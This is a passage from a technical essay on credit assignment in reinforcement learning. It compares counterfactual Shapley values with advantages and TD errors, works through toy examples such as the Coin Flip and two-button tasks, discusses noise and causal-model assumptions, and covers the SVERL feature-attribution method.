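The two-choice example shows that the bound is wrong. Take the successful episode again, with λ = 0 and exact values, so that the bias should be 0. To find the credit of x1, the estimator looks at the state after the first choice, which is worth 1/2 if x1 = 1 and 0 if x1 = 0:

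| Replaced | Correct f | Bootstrapped f |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 3/4 | 3/4 |

With weights of 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2, the correct column gives 3/8 and the bootstrapped column gives 1/2.

The error is in the first row. If the new x1 is again 1, the replay is on track, so it should reuse the recorded x2 = 1 and earn 1. But V predicts 1/2, because it estimates the return when the policy chooses x2 afresh. The same error is in the proof, which uses V as the expected return of every replay. That is correct only when the replay has no recorded actions left to reuse. In this episode the bias is (1 − λ)/8, however accurate V is.

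Li and colleagues list λ = 1 as the default for their training algorithm. This removes the bias, but also the noise reduction that bootstrapping was meant to provide.

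## Where Shapley credit and temporal-difference credit differ

In the successful two-choice episode, the advantages are 1/4 and 1/2, while the counterfactual Shapley values are 3/8 and 3/8. Both pairs add up to 3/4, so the methods divide the same total differently. Li and colleagues give no formula connecting the two, but one follows from their replay rules and the definition of V. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also links Shapley's axioms to TD(λ), but it divides value among several agents, not among one agent's actions.

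### One joining order or all of them

A replay can also start by redrawing every action from the agent's policy and then restore the recorded actions one at a time. A coalition then consists of the actions kept rather than the actions replaced, but the Shapley values are the same.

Suppose the environment is deterministic and the actions join in time order. Once the first t actions are back, the replay follows the recording as far as state sₜ₊₁, and from there the policy acts afresh. The expected return at this stage is

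Wₜ = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ + γᵗ V(sₜ₊₁)

The marginal contribution of action t is the change in W when it joins:

Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁ = γᵗ⁻¹ ( rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ) = γᵗ⁻¹ A(sₜ, xₜ)

The bracketed term is the TD error computed with correct values, which equals the advantage when the environment is deterministic. The advantage is therefore an action's marginal contribution when earlier actions are fixed and later ones are not yet chosen. The factor γᵗ⁻¹ appears only because the return discounts rewards from the start of the episode.

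The Shapley value averages over every joining order. With two actions there are only two orders:

| Joining order | Expected return at each stage | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x2, then x1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average | | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The first row contains the advantages. In the second row, the replay keeps x2 = 1 but still redraws x1, so it succeeds half the time. Each row adds up to 3/4 because the intermediate stages cancel. This holds for any order, and so for any weighted average of orders, as Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values*.

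The baseline can be chosen separately from the order, because the derivation also works if the redrawn actions come from a different baseline policy. V is then that policy's value function, and the time-order credits are its advantages. For example, if an agent always makes both choices correctly, the choices still receive credits of 1/4 and 1/2 when the baseline is a random policy.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

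Credit from a single order is a special case of a method that *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) introduced to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. The method gives each joining order a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the marginal contributions using those weights. The result always satisfies the efficiency, linearity and null-player axioms. It satisfies symmetry only if all the weights are equal, which gives the ordinary Shapley value.

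Frye and colleagues gave up symmetry because it doesn't account for causes. If two features completely determine each other, they are equally informative, and symmetry requires them to share the credit. Someone who knows which feature is the cause may want to give it all the credit. Frye and colleagues allow only orders in which known causes join before their effects. Partial causal knowledge rules out some orders, and a complete causal order can leave just one. They also describe the opposite choice, in which effects join first and a cause gets credit only for what its effects don't already explain.

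In one experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread the importance over the whole recording, but Shapley values that used time order fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because later steps added little to the information in earlier ones. As a check, they trained a separate classifier on the first t steps for every t, and the accuracies closely followed the running total of the time-order values. Advantages have a similar running total. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the value of the starting state plus the advantages so far equals the rewards so far plus the value of the current state.

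Li and colleagues are too harsh on advantages, as the link to asymmetric Shapley values shows. Their comparison table marks Direct Advantage Estimation as failing efficiency, although they cite the version by Pan and Schölkopf, whose skill and luck terms add up exactly to the return minus the starting value. They also mark the method as failing normality and effect scaling, and Shapley values as satisfying both. But a deterministic task with one decision has only one joining order, so the exact advantage equals the Shapley value there. Their assessment of causal power, the requirement that every cause gets some credit, is fairer, as an example below shows.

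### The average credit of an action

A second relation holds even in a random environment if the baseline is the agent's own policy. Two replays that differ only in whether they restore action t are the same up to step t.

- If they are off track at step t, both draw their next action from the agent's policy, so on average their returns are equal.
- If they are on track, one reuses the recorded action x and earns Q(s, x) on average from there. The other draws a fresh action and earns V(s) on average. The difference is the advantage.

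Averaging over joining orders, and over all episodes in which the agent took action x in state s at step t, gives

E[ φₜ | s, x ] = γᵗ⁻¹ · A(s, x) · Pₜ(s)

where Pₜ(s) is the average probability that the replay is still on track at step t. The derivation needs Li and colleagues' assumption of independent noise. Without it, the recorded outcomes would carry information about the others, and the replays would no longer earn Q and V on average.

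The second choice after x1 = 1 provides a check. In one of the two orders, x1 has already joined the coalition, so the replay always reaches the recorded second state. In the other, a coin toss sets x1, and the replay reaches that state half the time. P is therefore 3/4 on average. The advantages of the second choice are +1/2 and −1/2, so its Shapley values should be +3/8 and −3/8, and they are. For the first choice, P is 1 because every replay starts in the recorded first state. Its Shapley values after x1 = 1 are 3/8 in the successful episode and 1/8 in the failed one, and they average to the advantage of 1/4.

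Because P doesn't depend on x, the average Shapley values of the actions in a state have the same signs and the same ranking as the advantages, as long as P is above 0. However, they are smaller for later actions if replays tend to leave the recorded path for good. Suppose that different actions always lead to different states, that paths never meet again, and that the policy gave each recorded action a probability of p. When action t joins, the number of earlier actions that the replay still redraws is equally likely to be 0, 1, and so on up to t − 1. The replay stays on track only if every redraw repeats the recorded action, so

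Pₜ = ( 1 + p + p² + … + pᵗ⁻¹ ) / t

| Step t | Pₜ if p = 1/2 | Pₜ if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In a task of this kind, the average credit for the hundredth action of a random policy is a fiftieth of its advantage, even without discounting. The 128-state chain that Pan and colleagues used is the opposite extreme, because "up" and "down" lead to the same next state. A replay there always visits the same states, so P is 1 at every step and the undiscounted Shapley values equal the advantages.

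All of this holds only when the baseline is the agent's own policy. With any other baseline, the two replays draw their actions from different policies when they are off track, and the difference between them is no longer zero.

### When single episodes disagree

Change the two-choice example so that the reward is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they are the same. Whatever the agent chooses first, its chance of success is still 1/2, so the first choice has an advantage of 0. The credits are:

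| Episode | Return | Advantage of x1 | Advantage of x2 | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices differ | 1 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/8 | +3/8 |
| Choices are the same | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/8 | −3/8 |

If only x1 is redrawn in the successful episode, the replay repeats the recorded choice half the time and succeeds. The other half of the time, it enters the other state, draws a new x2 and succeeds half the time. Redrawing x1 therefore lowers the average return by 1/4, from 1 to 3/4. If x2 is already being redrawn, redrawing x1 as well does not change the average return. The Shapley credit for x1 is the average of 1/4 and 0, which is 1/8. The same calculation gives −1/8 for a failed episode.

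Here the advantage does lack causal power. It is 0 for the recorded first choice, even though that choice fitted the recorded second choice and changing it would have put the reward at risk. The Shapley value reflects this dependence, but it doesn't show that the first choice was a good one, because neither option is better than the other. Over many episodes the +1/8 and −1/8 cancel, as the formula requires when the advantage is 0, so an agent in training can learn nothing from them.

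Randomness in the environment produces a similar disagreement. For a single decision with a random reward r, the replay rules give

φ = A(s, x) + ( 1 − π(x | s) ) · ( r − Q(s, x) )

The last bracket is the luck in the outcome. The advantage excludes it, and a TD error with correct values includes all of it. The Shapley value includes only part of it, because a redraw sometimes repeats the recorded action and then reuses the recorded reward. In a one-step version of the umbrella problem with a 50 percent chance of rain, suppose the agent leaves the umbrella and gets wet. The skill and luck terms are −1/4 and −1/2, as before. The Shapley value includes half the luck term, so it is −1/4 − 1/4 = −1/2. If the agent leaves the umbrella and stays dry, the Shapley value is −1/4 + 1/4 = 0. Both values match the credits from CCA when Φ is the weather.

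Li and colleagues open their paper with a task meant to separate skill from luck. The first action selects one of two branches. The last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a coin toss decides it on the luck branch. Under a random policy, both branches have value 1/2, so the first action's advantage is 0 whichever branch it selects. They argue that the first action deserves more credit in a successful skill episode than in a luck episode, and report that only their method assigns credit this way.

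The claim holds only on average under their own rules. In a successful skill episode, the first action gets 1/8 and the last gets 3/8. In a luck episode, the first action gets +3/16 if the toss wins and −3/16 if it loses, which averages to 0. The first action therefore gets more credit for a lucky win than for a skilful one. The last action on the luck branch also gets ±3/16, although it had no effect, because replacing it can trigger a new coin toss.

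### Which order to use

Restoring actions in time order is attractive mainly because it avoids hypothetical situations in which it is unclear what the agent would have done. Other orders restore a later action while an earlier one is not yet fixed, so the replay may reach a different state before the later action. It can then either force that action anyway, as the do-Shapley value does, or redraw it, as Li and colleagues do, and the two methods can give different credits. In time order, the restored actions always form an unbroken run from the start, so this problem never arises. With time order in a deterministic environment, both methods give credits equal to the advantages.

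Heskes and colleagues agree that time order may be preferable when causes have a clear sequence, since people tend to credit the root cause of a chain of events. In other cases they prefer to average over all orders, and they give an example of how imposing one order can go wrong. A network computes whether two binary inputs differ, the same function as the reward in the last two-choice example. When the output is 1, the ordinary Shapley values are 1/4 for each input. Specifying that the first input precedes the second gives asymmetric values of 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the second.

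*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values to measure how much genes contribute to a prediction. It says that the symmetric and asymmetric values coincide if the features are treated as independent. This does not hold in general. The two inputs in the example above are independent, but the values still differ because the order matters whenever the players' effects interact.

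For actions, nobody has to guess the order, because the recording shows it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that asymmetric values behave inconsistently when the outcome causes the features, but this objection doesn't apply to actions either, because a return never causes the actions that earned it. The recorded order can still be arbitrary. An agent that must pack two items may pack either one first, and the advantages will depend on which it was.

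The case for symmetry is strongest in long sequences. Suppose a reward requires ten correct choices in a row, each made with probability 1/2. In a successful episode, the first choice has an advantage of 1/1,024 and the last has an advantage of 1/2, which is 512 times as much. Missing any one of the ten would have lost the reward, and the Shapley value gives them equal credit, about 0.1 each. The advantages correctly describe how the chance of success grew, but they would mislead someone who wants to know what the success depended on. Li and colleagues make the related criticism that advantages cannot "quantify an action's full potential under different action selections at other time steps".

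Psychologists have tested how people divide credit in sequences like these. Barbara Spellman proposed in 1997 that people judge an event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, which is essentially time-order credit. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues (2011), in *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions*, describe an earlier study that fits her proposal. Two players toss a coin in turn and win only if the coins match. When told that the coins didn't match, 92 percent of participants thought the first player was more likely to blame the second than the other way round. The advantage is 0 for the first toss and −1/2 for the second. Li and colleagues' credits of −1/8 and −3/8 also fit the result, but the equal split of −1/4 each that comes from forcing the later action does not.

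Gerstenberg and colleagues then ran an experiment that Spellman's model doesn't fully explain. They showed 41 participants the scores of three-person teams whose members competed one after another. Each athlete could score up to 10 points, and the team needed 15 to qualify. When all three had the same score and the team had already failed before the third athlete's turn, that athlete got about two points less blame, on a ten-point scale, than the average for the other two. This fits the model, but participants also blamed the third athlete less for a high score than for a low one, even when neither score could affect the probability of qualifying.

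In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) explain this by suggesting that people also consider whether a contribution would have mattered if things had gone differently. Exact advantages and Li and colleagues' rules cannot capture that consideration, because both give 0 to a choice made after success has become impossible. The do-Shapley value can, since in the original two-choice example, after x1 = 0, it gives the second choice +1/8 if it was right and −1/8 if it was wrong. People's judgements therefore seem to match different methods in different situations, and they don't settle which order is correct.

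An agent can learn V and Q from ordinary experience, but computing the Shapley value requires a simulator that can return to a recorded state and continue from there. With M sampled coalitions, Li and colleagues' method uses (1 + M)T environment steps for an episode of T steps.

| | Exact advantage | Counterfactual Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much did this action change the expected return when the agent took it? | How much did the observed return depend on this action, averaged over which other actions stay fixed? |
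| Order used | Time order only | All orders, with equal weight |
| Treatment of luck | Averages it out | Keeps part of it in each episode; it averages out over many |
| Baseline | The policy whose values the agent has learned, usually its own | Any chosen policy; the agent's own in training |
| Cost | T steps per episode, but many episodes to learn accurate values | 2^T coalitions for an exact answer, or (1 + M)T steps per episode for an estimate, plus a resettable simulator |

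## What each method must assume about the environment

A simulator makes replays possible, but even a perfect one doesn't fully determine the counterfactual Shapley value. From a simulator one can learn how likely each outcome is after each action. A replay also needs to know what a different action would have led to in this particular episode, with this episode's luck. The methods can be sorted by the highest of Pearl's levels (seeing, doing, imagining) that they need:

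| Method | Level | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, from TD learning, GAE or DAE | Doing | Actions chosen from the recorded state alone and, for bootstrapping, a state that records everything relevant to the future |
| State HCA, COCOA and RUDDER | Doing | An accurate classifier or return predictor as well |
| do-Shapley value | Doing | A way to force any combination of actions |
| CCA | Doing on average, imagining in a single episode | A summary that captures the luck and that the action didn't affect |
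| Counterfactual Shapley value | Imagining | A rule for how luck carries over to actions the agent didn't take, and a resettable simulator |

An agent can answer questions about doing by acting and recording what follows, but it cannot answer the questions in the last row this way, however much it acts. A task with a single decision shows this.

### Two buttons

An agent presses one of two buttons, each with probability 1/2. Whichever it presses, it gets a reward of 1 or 0 based on a fair coin flip. Both buttons have an expected reward of 1/2, so the advantage of pressing the left button is 0, even when the agent presses it and gets a reward of 1.

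For the counterfactual Shapley value, we redraw the button from the agent's own policy. Half the time the redraw picks the left button again, and the replay earns the recorded 1. Otherwise it picks the right button, and the result depends on how the machine works inside:

- If both buttons share one coin and pay on heads, the right button would also have paid. The credit is 1 − (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.
- If each button has its own coin, the right button would have paid half the time. The credit is 1 − (1/2 + 1/4) = 1/4.
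- If the buttons share one coin but the left pays on heads and the right on tails, the right button would have paid nothing. The credit is 1 − (1/2 + 0) = 1/2.

The agent can't tell these machines apart, because each button wins half the time in all of them and the agent can never press both buttons on the same toss. The three machines are therefore the same Markov decision process, yet the same win gets a different amount of credit in each.

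*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) defines a quantity as identifiable if any two structural causal models with the same causal graph and the same distribution of observed data give it the same value. The machines have the same graph, an arrow from the button to the reward, so the credit isn't identifiable. The replay rules of Li and colleagues always give 1/4, as if each button had its own coin.

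The third machine resembles the earlier example in which an agent packs an umbrella or sunglasses and the weather suits one of them. The credit of 1/2 seemed obviously right there because we know that packing sunglasses doesn't change the weather, but that knowledge doesn't come from the data. If packing sunglasses reversed the day's weather, it would still rain on half of all days with either item, and the agent's records would look the same. But on a rainy day when the agent packed the umbrella, packing sunglasses instead would have brought sunshine and also earned 1, so the umbrella's credit would be 0.

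Other counterfactual measures have this problem too. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) measures how much of the variation in an outcome comes from one cause. In its example, a cause W and a noise term E are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. The outcome is W + E in one model and W + W·E in the other. Both models give 0 or 2 equally often when W is 1, and 0 or −2 equally often when W is −1, but by this measure W explains half of the variation in the first model and all of it in the second.

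### The Coin Flip example

Li and colleagues use a one-step task, Coin Flip, to show that their measure of credit removes noise. The agent chooses X = 0 or 1, a fair coin gives U = 0 or 1, and the return is 100U + X. They write that the action's causal effect is 1 with zero variance, while the return has a variance of 2,500.

This is true if U is the same for both actions. The comparison is then between 101 and 100 or between 1 and 0, and the coin cancels. Their replay rules don't keep U, however. When the replay takes the other action, it draws a new return and therefore a new coin toss. With a uniform self-baseline, the credits are:

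| X | U | Return | Advantage | Credit if U is shared | Credit under the replay rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +25.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −24.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +24.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −25.5 |

Li and colleagues report an effect of 1, which is the credit for X = 1 when U is shared and the baseline always chooses 0. Under their replay rules, the worse action gets a credit of +24.5 after a lucky toss, and the better action gets −24.5 after an unlucky one.

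These figures average over many replays, which leaves the credit with half of the return's standard deviation. With a single replay per episode, as in most of their training, the variance doesn't fall. Half of the replays repeat the action and give a credit of exactly 0, and the other half compare two independent coin tosses, so the variance of the credit for a given action is 2,500.25, slightly more than the return's 2,500.

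Li and colleagues argue that two replays share noise, so the difference between their returns varies less the more strongly those returns are correlated. They acknowledge that a replay draws fresh noise once it leaves the recorded path, which weakens the correlation, but they expect the correlation to stay high when a replay replaces few actions, when transitions are nearly deterministic, or when rewards depend on shared hidden factors. However, in Coin Flip, a replay replaces only one action and the noise still doesn't cancel. Nearly deterministic transitions leave little noise to remove, and shared hidden factors violate the assumption behind the replay rules.

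### What the independence assumption settles

Li and colleagues use the term "counterfactual independence" for the assumption that every combination of state and action has its own noise. This assumption lets the simulator draw a new outcome wherever a replay differs from the recording.

Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that the independent-noise assumption might not hold in a given environment. They reply that it "does not constrain the MDP, only its SCM representation." One can write any decision process with independent noise without changing its transition probabilities. For example, the machine with one shared coin has the same transition probabilities as the machine with two.

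This is correct, and those probabilities are enough to determine quantities such as V, Q and the best policy. For a single decision, they also determine the average credit, which equals the advantage regardless of how the actions share their noise. In Coin Flip, the two credits for X = 1 average to +0.5 in both columns.

The reply doesn't settle which credit is right for one episode, because the credit depends on the representation chosen. If the machine really has one coin, the right button would have paid too, and a credit of 1/4 for pressing the left one is wrong. Li and colleagues list the assumption's exclusion of correlated noise as a limitation. This restricts the method's use for explanation.

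Their argument for the reply also supports the opposite assumption. They point out that one can sample from any distribution by drawing a uniform random number and looking up the outcome at that point of the cumulative distribution. With one number u per step, the machine would pay if u is above 1/2, whichever button the agent pressed, as with the shared coin. Making outcomes independent across actions requires a separate number for every state and action. Gao and Zhao use the same construction with one number per variable, which makes the outcomes of different actions rise and fall together.

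The assumption also covers the agent's own choices, so it matters even when the environment is deterministic. In the two-choice example, for the episode with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, Li and colleagues' rules give credits of −1/4 and 0 because they redraw x2 when the replay reaches the other state. If the agent instead made its second choice by comparing the same random number with 1/2 in either state, it would have chosen x2 = 1 in the other state too. The credits would then be −3/8 and +1/8, the same as the do-Shapley values.

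The agent is a program, so its designer can log the random numbers and find out which is right in this case. A simulated environment is also a program, so its code and random seed amount to a structural causal model. But two programmers could write the same game with the same probabilities and use the random numbers differently. Replays with the original seed would then give different credits in the two versions, and a player might reasonably regard that difference as an accident of the code.

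### Noise monotonicity and the Gumbel-max model

Triantafyllou and colleagues instead assume noise monotonicity. Each variable's outcomes have a fixed order, and a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome, whatever the action. A draw that is good for one action is therefore good for every action. In the two-button example, this means that both buttons share one coin and the credit is 0.

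They prove that this assumption makes counterfactuals identifiable. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), they add that every MDP has a representation that satisfies the assumption, and that it restricts only the counterfactuals. Li and colleagues defend independence in the same way. But the two assumptions lead to different credits for the same win, so fitting every MDP can't be a reason to believe either of them.

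Monotonicity also requires an order. Penalties and the severity of an illness have an obvious one, but the rooms of a building don't, and the order chosen can change how much credit an action gets. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability. Left leads to room A or B, and right leads to room B or C, each half the time. Only room C contains a reward, which is 1. The agent goes left and ends up in B. The credit for going left depends on whether going right would have led to C.

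If the order is A, B, C, a high draw leads to B on the left and C on the right. The agent went left and reached B, so its draw was high, and going right would certainly have led to C. If the order is B, A, C, its draw was low, and going right would have led to B again.

A third option avoids choosing an order. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives each possible outcome a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs, and the shape of the Gumbel distribution ensures that each outcome occurs with the right probability. If the action changes, the probabilities change but the random numbers stay the same.

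In the building, B beat A, so B's random number is probably high, and it would have beaten C with probability 2/3. These are the credits under each assumption:

| Assumption | Chance that right would have led to C | Credit for going left | Credit for the lucky win with two buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 1/2 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| Monotone, order A, B, C | 1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Monotone, order B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
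| Gumbel-max | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |

The advantages are −1/4 and 0 in every row.

The Gumbel-max model has counterfactual stability, which means that a replay changes the recorded outcome to another one only if the new action makes the other outcome more likely relative to the recorded one. The credit for the two buttons is 0 because changing the button doesn't change any probability. Stability is a plausible requirement, but it isn't enough to determine the credit. In the building, going right makes C more likely relative to B, so stability allows any chance from 0 to 1. The value of 1/3 comes from the Gumbel distribution.

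Triantafyllou and colleagues didn't know the true causal model in their study of sepsis treatment. To check how much the order matters, they repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen orders and reached similar conclusions. The choice of order therefore seems to matter little, at least for their averages over many cases. This check doesn't test monotonicity itself, because they assumed it with every order. They write that assumptions of this kind, including counterfactual stability, are often violated in practice.

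### Bounds instead of a single number

If nobody knows how the actions share their noise, one can report the whole range of possible credits. After a win with the two buttons, let q be the chance that the other button would also have paid. The credit is

1 − ( 1/2 + q/2 ) = (1 − q)/2

Any q from 0 to 1 is consistent with the data, so the credit could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. This range is nearly useless for an explanation because it doesn't show whether the choice mattered.

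The range is much narrower when one action pays far more often than the other. Suppose the left button pays 90 percent of the time and the right button 20 percent, and the agent presses left and wins. The two percentages add up to 110, so both buttons would pay on at least 10 percent of tosses and at most 20 percent. The left button wins on 90 percent of tosses, so q is between 1/9 and 2/9, and the credit is between 0.39 and 0.44. Assuming independent noise gives 0.40. The choice of assumption hardly matters here, and one can say with confidence that pressing left helped.

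Lee and colleagues use bounds on counterfactual Shapley values in an experiment on an image classifier for coloured digits. The error bars for these values show the range consistent with interventional data, while the error bars for the simpler Shapley values show only estimation error. More data would shrink the estimation error but not remove the range.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also suggest bounds for sequential decisions, but warn that these would not preserve efficiency. The highest possible credits for two actions may come from different causal models, so the sum of the upper bounds generally isn't meaningful.

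Bounds can also be hard to compute. According to Gao and Zhao, assuming that outcomes rise and fall together gives the lowest possible value of their measure for many groups of causes, but there is no general formula for the highest. The assumption therefore makes a cause in those groups look as unimportant as the data allow. Similarly, in the two-button example, the shared coin gives the lowest credit in the range.

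Another option is to answer an easier question with the do-Shapley value, which divides an average effect of interventions among the actions. The value is therefore the same for all three machines (0 for either button). It treats cooperating actions symmetrically but doesn't account for what the recorded outcome implies about the agent's luck.

### Hidden confounders

When an agent learns from someone else's decisions, it may be unable to identify advantages because of unrecorded confounders, which are factors that influence both the action and the outcome. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors who choose an aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. If the records don't include that judgement, a beneficial treatment can look harmful.

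The drug example in the first section is the opposite case, a harmful drug that looks beneficial. If the state leaves out the patients' symptom, TD learning from those records would estimate Q values of 0.74 with the drug and 0.32 without it, so it would give the drug positive credit however many records it had.

In the notation of da Costa Cunha and colleagues, with u for the hidden factor, the records contain

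E[R | s, x] = Σ E[R | s, x, u] P(u | s, x)

while the effect of the action is the same sum with P(u | s) instead of P(u | s, x). The two are equal if the choice of action depends only on s, as it does when an agent collects its own experience. If the records do include u, one can average over it with the weights P(u | s) and recover the true effect.

A counterfactual replay can be wrong even when the agent chooses every action itself. Suppose a robot slips at step 3 because the floor is wet, but the state doesn't record that the floor is wet. A replay that takes another route draws new outcomes as if the floor were no more likely to be wet than usual, even though the slip is evidence that it was. Li and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that all noise terms are independent, including across steps. In practice, the designer has to include any such lasting factor in the state.

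### Returning to a recorded state

Li and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can be reset to a recorded state, which limits where it can be used. Grid worlds and many simulated robots can easily be reset this way, but a hospital can't. If the environment is deterministic, an agent can also return to a state by repeating its recorded actions from the start, which takes extra steps. Li and colleagues write that no method in their experiments received extra simulator access, and they count the environment steps of every method. But step counts don't account for the ability to reset, which only their method needs.

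A replay also requires knowing what each decision-maker would do in states that never occurred. Researchers can query a trained agent's policy, but they have to build a model of how a human clinician decides. Querying a policy can also be slow. In one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' experiments, a language model gave instructions to two simpler agents, and querying the language model took over 90 percent of the time needed to sample a counterfactual trajectory.

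Without a simulator, an agent could learn a model of the environment and run the replays in it. Errors in the model would then cause errors in the credit, and they can accumulate over a long replay. Even a perfect learned model would give only the probability of each outcome after each action, so the two-button problem would remain.

The replay rules also require detecting when a replay is in the same state as the recording at the same step. In a small grid world such as DoorKey, a replay can easily rejoin the recorded path. In a continuous space, a robot that moves its arm a tenth of a millimetre further is in a different state. It will practically never return to exactly the recorded state, so the replay discards all later recorded actions and draws new ones.

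This greatly affects the size of the credits, because with a self-baseline an action's average credit shrinks as the probability that the replay still follows the recorded trajectory falls. If the actions are continuous too, a redraw practically never repeats the recorded action, and that probability falls to 1/t at step t. The hundredth action would then get on average 1 percent of its advantage, even without discounting. Including the full history in the state has the same effect, although it is a common way to make a state Markov.

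One could treat two states as the same if they are close enough. The credits would then depend on the chosen distance, and a replay would jump slightly each time it reused a recorded next state.

It is better to model the noise explicitly, if one can justify it. Suppose the next state is m(s, x) + u, where m is a known function and u is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. One can subtract m(s, x) from the recorded next state to find u, then apply the same gust on any other path. States need not be matched, and the noise in Coin Flip would cancel exactly as Li and colleagues describe. This requires the stronger assumption that the gust pushes the robot equally whatever it is doing. Li and colleagues have so far tested their method only on small tasks with discrete states, and list Atari games and the MuJoCo robot simulator as future work.

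## Credit to state variables and to other agents

A replay shows how an episode would have gone had the agent acted differently, but not what the agent was reacting to. For example, someone who asks why a self-driving car turned right may want to know whether it was following a road sign. Answering this requires assigning credit to features, the individual values that make up a state.

When several agents act together, credit must also go to the other agents, because one agent's action may affect the outcome mainly through how the others respond.

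### Three questions about what an agent sees

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced SVERL, a method in which the players are the features of one state. A coalition C is the set of features that the agent can see, and the calculation hides the rest. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues use SVERL to explain three things. Each has its own characteristic function v, which gives the worth of a coalition:

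- Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes action x in state s. Here v(C) = E[ π(x | S), given that S matches s on C ].
- The outcome is the expected return from s. Here v(C) is the expected return if the agent acts on the features in C alone, using the behaviour probabilities above, whenever it is in s, and follows its usual policy everywhere else.
- A prediction is somebody's estimate V̂ of the expected return. Here v(C) = E[ V̂(S), given that S matches s on C ].

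S is a random state, drawn in proportion to how often the agent visits it. For example, if the agent can see only that it is in the second column of a grid, the calculation averages over all the states it visits in that column.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three targets with a vehicle that passes two junctions. The sign at the first has an arrow to the right and gives the distance as 10 miles. The sign at the second has an arrow to the left and says 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to equally short routes, but a wrong turn at the second ends the episode. The arrow and the distance get equal credit, and each one's Shapley value is:

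| Junction | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The behaviour credits are for the turn the vehicle took. Without the sign, it would take each turn half the time. Seeing either feature raises the probability of the correct turn to 1, so the two features share an increase of 0.5. At the first junction, this increase has no effect on the return, because both routes are equally good. At the second, seeing the sign raises the expected return from 4, the average of 9 and −1, to 9, so the two features share an increase of 5. The prediction credits are negative at the first junction only because the sign shows that the vehicle is still far from its destination.

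### Why explaining V does not explain performance

Before SVERL, several research groups had applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function, V. Beechey and colleagues use a small gridworld to show that the result does not identify which features help the agent do well, even though V measures how well it does.

The grid has two rows of two states, with goals above the top row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal adds 10. Moving north is best in every state, so the agent always does. The agent visits all four states equally often, and its expected return is 8 from the bottom two and 9 from the top two.

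Now take the bottom-left state and divide its predicted return between the row and the column:

| Features known | Predicted return | Actual return if the agent sees only these |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8 |
| Column | 8.5 | 8 |
| Row | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Revealing the row lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether it is revealed before or after the column, and revealing the column never changes the prediction. The Shapley values for the prediction are therefore −0.5 for the row and 0 for the column. But the agent goes north whatever it sees, so hiding either variable would not change its return, and the outcome credits are 0 for both.

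The −0.5 correctly reflects that an observer who knows the row should expect a lower return. It does not mean that seeing the row hurts the agent.

A state variable can also have zero prediction credit but high outcome credit. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so V is 0 in every state and every square gets a prediction credit of 0. But if the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent can't see them, it may fail to block and lose, so those two squares get the highest outcome credits.

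In a simple version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, one clue gets two credits with opposite signs. The secret code consists of two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. The clue's outcome credit is positive because it helps the agent choose its next guess. Its prediction credit is negative because a clue of 0 would have left only BB, a better position for the agent.

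### When a feature makes the agent do worse

Outcome credits can also be negative. In a five-state gridworld from Beechey and colleagues, state 1 is in the left column and states 2, 3 and 4 are stacked in the right column, with a goal above them. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2, which share the bottom row. It should go east from state 1 and north from the others. Going north in state 1 costs 1 and leaves the agent where it is. From state 1, the expected returns are:

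| Features the agent can see | Probability of going east | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 | 0 |
| Row | 1/3 | 4 |
| Column | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

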